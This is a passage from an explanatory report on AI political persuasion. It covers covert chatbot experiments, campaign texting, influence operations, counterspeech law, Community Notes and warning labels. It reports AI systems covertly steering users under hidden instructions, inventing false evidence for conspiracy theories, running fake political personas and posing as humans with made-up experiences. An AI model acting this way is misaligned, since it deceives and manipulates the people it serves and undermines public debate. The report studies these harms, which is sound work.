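| Tuition policy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One month | About 38% |
| British political issues, GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Election candidates, several models | One month | About a third |
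| British policy, AI in the expert comparison | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| British policy, humans in the expert comparison | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

In September 2026, five to ten months after their expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the policies once more. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children.

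Feelings about political opponents may change back even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes talking to a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. They felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards, but most of that increase had faded a week later.

The decay makes lasting persuasion more expensive. The earlier estimate of $74 per persuaded voter through Meta ads assumed that one listener in 20 would stay persuaded. If a lasting shift of 1.9 points means that about one in 53 does, a rough conversion, the cost rises to about $194. The decay matters much less to a campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election, because they vote before most of the effect fades. A government that wants to change a population's beliefs would have to keep the conversations going, and nobody has yet shown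 whether repeating them sustains the effect.

### What paid participants can and cannot show

In the expert comparison, listeners earned about £12 an hour, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an engagement check. This helps in measuring acceptance because everyone gave the task at least some attention. Random assignment also means that the conversation itself must have caused the difference between the groups. But the payment and screening make these experiments useless for estimating how many people would have started the conversation, or kept reading, without pay.

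Comparisons between AI and human persuaders are more reliable than the absolute effect sizes, because both had equally attentive listeners. But the setting may still have favoured the AI, because its lead depended on long replies. A paid participant has a reason to read 294 words, while a voter who receives them in a text message may stop after the first line. AI's advantage over humans is therefore likely to shrink when listeners are less attentive.

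The rules also slowed the humans down. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied, whereas a campaign volunteer can keep good answers ready to send. The humans were also strangers to their listeners, so an AI that beat them might not beat a friend or a family doctor, whom people already trust.

Some participants may have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This could inflate ratings taken right after a conversation, but it is unlikely to explain a difference between AI and human persuaders that remained five to ten months later.

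The experiments also had no opposing persuader. In an election, a voter who has talked to one side's chatbot will also see the other side's ads, read the news and argue with relatives, and may talk to a rival chatbot. Most people seldom have the kind of conversation that participants in these experiments were paid to have. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that covertly promoted a policy during people's everyday use had only about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

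## How much AI persuasion appears outside experiments?

So far there is little sign that AI persuasion changes many minds outside experiments, mostly because few people have long political conversations with a chatbot unless someone pays them to. Evidence of this limited effect is strongest for the chatbots people use every day and much weaker for fake accounts on social media, where a successful operation might never be discovered.

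### A chatbot with a secret opinion

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot service for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* to test how far a company could sway its own users. The service had web search, a voice mode and most other features of ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. For the first four weeks, they paid people to use the service for tasks such as planning trips, so that people would get to know and trust it.

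In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instructions.
- 632 people also used it without the instructions, but after eight weeks they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

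The chatbot had secret instructions to add a sentence or two about basic income when a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday topics lead to it, which should have made covert persuasion easy.

They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on their scale from 1 to 5. The table gives each effect with its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

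| What the chatbot did | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks (whole group) | 0.034 | Just below 0 to 0.069 |
| The same, for people who actually met an argument (estimate) | 0.068 | 0.000 to 0.136 |
| Argued covertly for social media, with people paid to discuss it | 0.168 | 0.095 to 0.240 |
| Argued openly about basic income once | 0.36 | 0.305 to 0.412 |

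Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Velez and colleagues also estimated that, in a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot would have moved the result by one percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

The confidence interval for the covert effect barely includes zero. The researchers call the effect statistically significant because they had committed in advance to testing only for movement in the direction the chatbot argued. The data are consistent with no effect, or with one twice as large as the estimate, but not with one close to the effect of the open conversation.

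### Why the effect was so small

Many participants rarely or never saw the chatbot's arguments. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then put an economic news story and suggested topics on everyone's home page. This nearly doubled the share, but four in ten people still never saw the subject mentioned, largely because the chatbot rarely used its openings. The researchers estimate that the average participant had about 18 conversations with an opening, but the chatbot, which was instructed to hold back unless the subject came up naturally, mentioned basic income in only 11% of them. Some mentions were hedged, and only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

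Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who answered the final survey, the secret instructions raised the share who encountered an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert chatbot's overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on people who encountered an argument because of the instructions. So low exposure roughly halved the chatbot's effect, and something else made its arguments only about a fifth as effective as the open conversation.

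The most likely reason is that the arguments were short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the estimate was 0.099, though the researchers didn't assign those openings at random.

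More exposure did not detectably increase the effect. The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the covert chatbot persuaded both groups about equally. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because the groups differed by only about one conversation per person. If each conversation added the same small amount, the top third would have moved about 0.03 standard deviations further, and the experiment was too small to detect that difference. The weekly surveys also showed no sign of the effect building up.

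An earlier test on the same service had a larger effect. For nine days in July, the chatbot secretly argued that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up, and the researchers paid participants to discuss it. A comparison group got a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had nearly disappeared after nine weeks. A chatbot can therefore persuade people while hiding its aim, but it persuades far less when it has to wait for an opening and keep its argument to a sentence or two.

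### Did people notice?

The covert group was more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased, by 0.12 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.21), and that it was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22). This group was also less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost, because it could drive users away. The evidence is mixed. People in the covert group said they were less likely to keep using the chatbot, but the differences were small, at about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. During the eight weeks, they trusted the chatbot about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages. However, they earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to stay.

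A company could argue more forcefully, but people would be more likely to notice. Participants rated the open conversation as far more biased than a neutral chat, by 1.28 standard deviations. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and news outlets quickly reported it.

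The effect measured in the experiment may be larger than covert persuasion would have in ordinary use. It is easier to persuade people about basic income than about abortion or a presidential candidate, and the researchers paid people to chat and added features that created more openings for persuasion. The effect may also be smaller than a determined company could achieve. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, which they deliberately kept restrained, whereas a company could also train its model to persuade or have it search sources that favour one side. Participants had also used the chatbot for only a few weeks and had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information.

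### Where is all the AI persuasion?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use an AI that out-argues experts, its effects should be visible by now. He finds no sign of them in the 2026 American midterm elections, in foreign influence operations or in his own experience of social media. He thinks experiments test persuasion in unusually easy conditions because participants have volunteered their attention, whereas a real canvasser first has to get people to listen.

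Campaigns spent at least $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that this was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent about $62,000 or less in that cycle. Most of the spending came late, since Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had counted less than half the final figure by early September, from at least 164 ads.

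Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-generated ads, and Republicans lost badly. James Talarico, one of the candidates shown most often in deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads.

But these ads have little in common with the chatbots in the experiments. A video can't answer an objection or keep adding claims, which seems to be what gives AI its advantage. The experiments would therefore lead us to expect these ads to work no better than other ads. AI made these ads cheaper to produce, but the $187 million went on getting people to see them.

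Tadepalli thinks the polls are the most compelling evidence. If AI ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This counts against any claim that AI ads swing elections by several points, but it can't rule out a small effect, because Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the ads. Polls can also be wrong by several points for unrelated reasons, and any voters the ads persuaded before the last polls would already have appeared in them.

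### Texts that few people answer

Campaign texting is a fairer test, because the AI holds a conversation with anyone who replies. According to Tadepalli, one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. In the Wisconsin judicial race, about 0.9% replied.

A company that sells AI texting gives higher figures. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said his company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. The figures are consistent if he counts only the longer exchanges as conversations, since 5% to 10% of 2.5 million is 125,000 to 250,000 replies, and 10% to 20% of those is 12,500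 to 50,000.

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply. If every reply led to a full conversation and one conversation in 20 persuaded the voter, as in the earlier cost estimates, the campaign would gain 85 votes, less than 0.1% of the number of people it texted. If only the 10% to 20% of repliers who stay engaged are counted, it would gain between 9 and 17.

No election result could reveal an effect that small. The polling error that Tadepalli cites was more than 40 times larger. A campaign could test for it by texting a random half of its list and comparing how the two halves vote, but it would need about four million voters in each half to reliably detect a gain of a tenth of a point. The reply rates support Tadepalli's view that AI struggles to get people's attention, but they don't show whether it persuades the people who answer.

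In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) agrees that AI probably doesn't yet beat professionals in the real world, but stresses how little anyone knows. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch's definition of persuasion includes capturing attention and building relationships, which the standard experiments barely test.

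### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

A company that wanted to influence its users wouldn't have to text them, but it would still need them to talk to its AI about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined a sample of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 25 conversations (0.01%), and about five (0.002%) broke Anthropic's rules on election integrity.

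These shares don't measure how often any one person discusses an election. On the service that Velez and colleagues built, only 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.74%) during the eight weeks concerned the midterms. But the average participant had 64 conversations, so there was about one midterm conversation for every two participants. Participants were paid weekly and would probably have chatted less without the payment.

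The September figures also don't cover the period that matters most. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But for judicial races and ballot measures, people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote.

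Someone who asks Claude about an obscure ballot measure on Election Day probably knows little about it and may vote within hours, so any effect of the answer has little time to fade. The chatbot also doesn't have to bring up the subject itself. The social media test resembles this situation more closely than the basic income experiment does. There is no evidence that Anthropic or any other company has used such questions to favour one side, but a company that tried to would probably have more influence over little-known contests than over a presidential race.

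### Covert influence operations

Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence operations comes from OpenAI's first report about them, from May 2024. The report described five operations that had used the company's models, none of which scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that provoke a change of policy or a call to violence. Several of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

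That report is now two and a half years old, but later cases also show limited reach. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts for several clients. Claude wrote posts and decided when each account should comment on, like or share real people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. The operator seemed to want long relationships with other users more than viral posts, so reach may be a poor measure of its success.

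The Breakout Scale also measures how far a message spreads, not how many people it persuades. A post could reach millions of people and persuade nobody, while a fake account with 40 friends could slowly persuade several of them. Researchers have occasionally measured persuasion directly. Morgan Wack and colleagues, writing in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, studied a fake American news site with links to Russia that had begun using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles. AI helped the site publish more, and people in a survey experiment found its articles about as persuasive as before. The experiment couldn't show how many real readers believed them.

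AI companies also see only what people do with their own models. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later requests indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no record with any AI company. Company reports are therefore better evidence of what people attempt than of how much AI propaganda exists.

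### Personas that work together

Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 about "AI swarms", large groups of AI-controlled personas that work towards a common goal. Each persona would keep its own identity and remember earlier conversations. The personas would vary what they write, watch how people respond and adjust with little human supervision. This would make them harder to detect than older bot networks, which were often easy to spot because they posted the same text.

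Schroeder and colleagues see false consensus as the main danger. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a hundred personas that appear to agree might influence someone who would never read a long argument from any of them. The experiments on persuasive conversation don't measure this effect. Personas can also reach people who never start a chat, because their posts appear alongside those of real people, but only if the platform's ranking system shows them.

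Schroeder and colleagues mostly described what the technology makes possible. The network that Anthropic found had some of these features, including personas that responded to real users, but a person was selling the service and setting its aims. Tadepalli mentions another case, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. He doubts that anonymous accounts using stock phrases changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but he offers this as an anecdote, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

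Better evidence that AI personas can persuade strangers comes from a secret experiment on Reddit. From late 2024 to early 2025, a University of Zurich team posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some comments claimed false personal experience, such as working as a trauma counsellor. The team's draft reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, and that nobody on the forum had voiced a suspicion that an AI wrote them. The researchers then told the moderators, who made the experiment public. After an outcry, the team dropped its plans to formally publish the results.

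The draft's figures never went through the checks of a published paper, and people come to that forum prepared to change their minds, unlike most social media users. But nobody paid these people to take part, and the AI's comments competed with human ones for their attention. The case also weakens the argument that AI persuasion must be rare because few people have seen it. Members of a forum devoted to close argument read these comments for months, and they learned that an AI had written them only because the researchers told the moderators.

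### The case against alarm

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay set out the fullest version of the sceptical case in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that people already have more political content than they could read, so producing more of it changes little. Most people get their news from a few familiar sources, and those who want false stories that flatter their side can already find plenty. Votes also depend heavily on party loyalty, personal identity and the economy, none of which a chatbot can easily change.

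Simon and Altay also worry that alarm about AI distracts people from more serious threats to elections, such as politicians who intimidate voters or attack the press. In his later article, Simon adds that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion "for good and ill". If a propagandist can't get people to talk to a chatbot, a health service trying to get them to quit smoking will struggle too.

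The evidence since then mostly supports Simon and Altay's argument that attention is hard to get. Very few people reply to campaign texts, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the chatbot's subject in eight weeks of paid use, though this was partly because the chatbot passed up most opportunities to raise it. The experiments give less support to their argument that opinions are hard to change. The open conversation about basic income shifted the views of both supporters and opponents of the policy, and chatbots in other experiments shifted some voters' views even of candidates.

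One reply to the sceptics is that elections can be decided by very few votes. Suppose a quarter of voters regularly used one chatbot, and covert persuasion moved them by one percentage point, the estimated effect in the vote on basic income. The total effect would be a quarter of a point. In Florida in 2000, where nearly six million people voted for president, that would have been about 15,000 votes, and George W. Bush won the state by 537. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. But their one-point estimate isn't distinguishable from zero, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where people already have firm views.

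Another reply is that successful covert persuasion may go unseen, since researchers and companies learn mainly about operations that someone has caught. This is a fair objection to judging influence operations by the ones in company reports. It applies less to the basic income experiment, where the researchers knew who had the biased chatbot and could measure its effect whether or not anyone noticed. The objection is strongest for coordinated networks of personas, which no comparable experiment has tested. But it doesn't show that such networks are succeeding, because a lack of evidence is equally consistent with failed operations and hidden ones.

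Sceptics have a harder time answering the growing use of chatbots. Anthropic reports that more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any previous American election. More use won't necessarily mean more persuasion if people only ask for recipes and help with spreadsheets. The effect depends on how often they bring political questions to a chatbot, because then it already has their attention. In the social media test, where people reliably raised the subject, covert persuasion had about five times the effect it had in the basic income experiment.

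## Can counterspeech still answer cheap persuasion?

Counterspeech still works against AI persuasion when it reaches the people who heard the falsehood. In one set of experiments, a correction given immediately after a misleading conversation slightly more than reversed its effect. Outside experiments, corrections often arrive late and miss many of the people who need them, and people can't rebut falsehoods in private conversations they don't see.

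### Holmes, Brandeis and a false medal

In 1919, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a group of Russian immigrants sentenced to twenty years in prison for leaflets against sending American troops to Russia. In his dissent, reproduced in the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He would let the government step in only when it was immediately dangerous to let time correct bad advice.

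Holmes also thought these defendants were too obscure to do any harm, writing that nobody could suppose "a silly leaflet by an unknown man" would hinder the war effort. This reasoning is weaker today, because an unknown man can use a chatbot to hold a million conversations if he can find enough people willing to talk to it.

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1927 that if "there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood and fallacies", the remedy is more speech. If there is no time, the government may suppress the speech, but only to prevent a serious harm. His opinion, in the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California*, became the classic statement of the counterspeech doctrine. He still voted to uphold California's conviction of Anita Whitney for helping to organise a branch of the Communist Party, partly because she had not argued at trial that the danger was remote.

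The U.S. Supreme Court relied on both opinions in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). At a public meeting of a California water board, Xavier Alvarez had introduced himself as a retired marine who held the Medal of Honor. He had never won the medal, and lying about it was a federal crime. The Court struck down the law. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that counterspeech had already dealt with the lie, since people had ridiculed Alvarez online, newspapers had reported what he did, and a fellow board member had called for his resignation. He added that the government could publish a searchable list of medal winners.

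The government objected that many false claims would go unchallenged. Kennedy replied that the government had no evidence for this and would also have to show that unchallenged lies damaged the public's view of the medal. Under his approach, doubts about whether counterspeech works are not enough to justify a restriction. But only three other justices joined his opinion. Two more agreed with the result for narrower reasons, and three dissented.

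Alvarez's lie was also unusually easy to answer. He told it in public under his own name, people could check it, and nobody had to act on it by a deadline.

None of these judges claimed that truth always wins, and Holmes called the whole theory an experiment. But counterspeech can replace suppression only if four things are roughly true:

- The reply arrives before people act on the falsehood.
- It reaches the people who heard the falsehood.
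- It costs no more than the falsehood did.
- Truth has some advantage once people have heard both sides.

Wu doubted that a reply could get through a flood of other messages, and Hasen doubted that truth had much of an advantage. Both wrote before anyone could test these doubts with an AI arguing each side.

### Does truth have an advantage?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first three of the four experiments, a fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false.

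| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 |

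Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and its safeguards made almost no difference. People also preferred the misleading version, which they found more informative and less adversarial, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed.

The debunking AI did produce large changes of mind more often than the misleading AI. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading AI persuaded many people that the theory might be true, while the debunking AI persuaded a smaller number to drop it almost entirely.

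Instructing the model to be accurate cut its misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and left its debunking effect about as large as before. Part of the reduction came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it listed accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points. Where the model did promote the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect, because it could arrange true facts to suggest a false conclusion, which leaves little to correct for a fact-checker who goes claim by claim.

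This seems to conflict with the political experiments, in which training that made models more accurate did not make them less persuasive. The likely explanation is that both sides of most policy questions can be argued well using true claims, whereas little true evidence supports a false conspiracy theory. Making AI more accurate should therefore help counterspeech most in disputes about facts, and much less when a campaign uses true but one-sided arguments about taxes or immigration.

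One recent model, GPT-5.2, already behaved as if it had the instruction. When Costello and colleagues told it to promote the theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it usually argued against the theories instead, and belief in them fell by 14 points. The other three models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, and more than 80% of the checkable claims that Gemini and Grok made for the theories were false. A developer can evidently make a model favor the truth, but most had not done so, and someone who runs their own model can choose not to.

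In the last experiment, the researchers also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share willing to post in support rose by only about nine points, an increase that could be due to chance. Gemini had no detectable effect. People may be more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation.

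Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking might win when rival bots compete. This is encouraging, but nobody in the study published a post, and the sample included only undecided people, not the committed believers who may do much of the sharing.

### How many people would a correction have to reach?

After the conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points and ended about six points below where it had started. One participant began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. The misleading conversation raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

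These conditions were close to ideal. The correction came immediately, the second AI knew exactly which false claims the first had made, and every misled participant heard it. Even if all corrections worked this well, they would have to reach about 70% of the people the AI had misled to return average belief to its starting level. At 70%, the six-point drop among people who heard a correction would cancel the 13.6-point rise among those who didn't. A correction that came a week later, from a stranger who could only guess what the chatbot had said, would probably have to reach more people.

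### Corrections on X

The best field evidence on speed and reach comes from Community Notes, which lets volunteers on X add corrections to misleading posts. The volunteers rate one another's notes, and X shows a note publicly only if enough raters agree that it is helpful.

Notes reduce reposting once they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites one estimate that reposts fall by 46% after a post gets a note and another that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. People on both the right and the left repost less, according to *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026). This suggests that partisans don't simply ignore corrections.

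But most notes come too late. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a note halves the remaining 20%, it prevents only about 10% of the total. The same note would prevent 40% if it appeared after the first 20%. This helps explain why notes can sharply reduce later engagement with individual posts, while their introduction reduced total engagement with misinformation only slightly.

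*GitSearch* (2026) reports a median of 17 hours for a note to reach agreement. At that pace, a false post made at 6 p.m. the day before an election would typically get its note at 11 a.m. on election day, after many people had voted. That is too late to meet Brandeis's condition, but the same delay would matter much less for a false claim about a policy that Congress will debate for a year.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports that only around 11.5% of proposed notes are published, and that a tenth of the contributors write about 58% of all notes. Some of the unpublished notes are presumably bad or duplicates, so the figure doesn't mean that 88.5% of misleading posts go uncorrected. But a system that relies so heavily on a small group of volunteers would struggle if AI multiplied the number of posts that needed checking.

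Since July 2025, X has also let people use AI to write Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* cites an analysis in which raters judged AI-written notes helpful more often than human ones. Human raters still decide which notes appear, and most notes already fail to get enough ratings. Now that AI has made notes easier to write, the shortage is of raters rather than writers. At an 11.5% success rate, almost 9,000 notes must be proposed for a thousand to be published.

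Letting AI do the rating too would remove the delay, but people might trust the notes less. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) argues that any use of AI has to preserve human judgement about which notes are helpful. *Needs More Ratings* instead looks for a better way to select notes, so that good ones are more likely to be published.

### What does a reply cost?

AI has made corrections about as easy to write as falsehoods. In the first three conspiracy experiments, an AI fact-checker rated 95,707 claims, which would have taken a person about four years of full-time work at five minutes per claim. The reply may also need to come from an AI, since Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than elite debaters.

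The third premise of the case for limits was that remedies such as counterspeech depended on persuasion being expensive. This is mostly wrong for writing, because its cost has fallen for both sides, but reaching listeners can still cost one side far more than the other. A company can talk to its own chatbot users for about five cents a conversation. An opponent who wanted to reply would have to win the same people's attention, at about $3.68 a conversation through Meta ads, roughly 74 times as much. If only one in ten users had heard the falsehood and the opponent couldn't tell which ones, each corrected person would cost about $37.

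The imbalance is much smaller between two campaigns that both send texts or buy ads, because they pay similar prices. It is also smaller when a third party that already has the audience's attention is willing to carry the reply, as newspapers were with Alvarez.

### Labels and warnings

A warning avoids some of these problems because people see it before the persuasion begins. The person giving it doesn't need to know what the falsehood will be. But the warning has to contain something people don't already know.

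In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested AI labels and disclosure of a chatbot's instructions on 1,500 British adults in the week before an EU rule began requiring providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Everyone talked to the same persuasive chatbot about a policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which specified the side it would argue for and directed it to hide its aim.

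The chatbot moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with the AI label. Of those who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards. But 98% to 99% of participants in every group said they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. Labels might have more effect on social media posts, where people often can't tell who or what wrote them.

Showing people the chatbot's instructions cut the effect to 6.3 points. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they didn't become noticeably angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign therefore has a reason to avoid persuasive chatbots or, if it is dishonest, to lie about their instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that disclosure depends on what the operator reports, and say it should be binding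 and open to audit.

A warning can work without any help from the AI's operator. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning before they talked to an AI about housing policy or another political question. It said that AI models sound confident, can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Adding which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

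The second result matters because a school, a newspaper or a government can give the general warning without knowing who is trying to persuade whom. The warning also didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall. But participants read it immediately before the conversation, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. A longer exercise might have a more lasting effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing a language model in training, and this made them less susceptible to AI persuasion across several realistic scenarios. They also learned more about AI, but that didn't explain why they became harder to persuade.

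Half of the persuasive effect remained in both warning experiments. If the warnings worked equally well outside the laboratory, a campaign could offset them by reaching twice as many people.

### Warnings can protect falsehoods too

Neither experiment tested whether people could still learn from an AI that was telling the truth. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) came closer in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on a question such as whether rent control is beneficial or tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, then argued for the economists' view.

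Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had been trained on data skewed towards the opposing party's sources. The strongest version also described the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Democrats saw him with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi.

The strong warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. Without a warning, 34% of people completely gave up the mistaken belief, compared with 22% of those who saw the strong warning. Those who were warned wrote more and argued harder, as people tend to do when they feel they are defending their side. They didn't ignore the chatbot or dismiss what it said.

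Propagandists who can't refute a fact-checker can easily blunt corrections by telling people in advance that the fact-checker works for the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats and Republicans opposite stories about the same chatbot, and found no significant difference in how well the stories worked. An accusation of bias can therefore weaken a truthful correction even if the accusation is inconsistent or unfair.

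General warnings may be less harmful than partisan ones, since Orchinik and Rand found that the partisan warning caused a small loss of trust in AI and general warnings caused no significant loss. But if a general warning reduced a truthful AI's influence as much as a misleading one's, people would be no better at telling them apart. Orchinik and Rand recognise this problem and say future work should find ways to reduce manipulation while keeping the benefits of accurate AI.

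### Persuasion that opponents cannot see

Private conversations are the hardest case for counterspeech. A rival campaign can watch a television ad and answer it the same evening, but it can't see what a chatbot tells someone at home. It also can't rely on the listener to report a problem, because people seldom spot inaccurate claims and often miss one-sidedness. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people towards sponsored products. When it had instructions to conceal this, only 15% of participants said they had noticed any bias. Their average score for correctly identifying the promoted products was 9.5%, with anyone who had noticed nothing scored as zero. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* offers some reassurance, since it argues that a company would need to persuade openly to have much effect, which regulators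 and customers could respond to more easily. But if covert persuasion became stronger, opponents still couldn't see the conversations they would need to answer.

Outsiders can recover some of this visibility by testing chatbots. Campaigns that already monitor chatbots' answers, for example, could publish corrections when those answers are wrong. This works best when a chatbot gives everyone similar answers. If it adapts its argument to each user's history, a test account may never see the version that persuades someone else. Companies could let independent auditors examine samples of real conversations, but that would intrude on privacy unless users agreed or the company removed identifying details.

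### Do rival persuaders cancel out?

If every campaign has a persuasive chatbot, the chatbots' effects on the vote might cancel out. Suppose two campaigns each hold 100,000 conversations and each persuades one listener in 20. Both gain 5,000 votes, and the result doesn't change. If one of them reaches twice as many people, it gains 5,000 more votes than the other.

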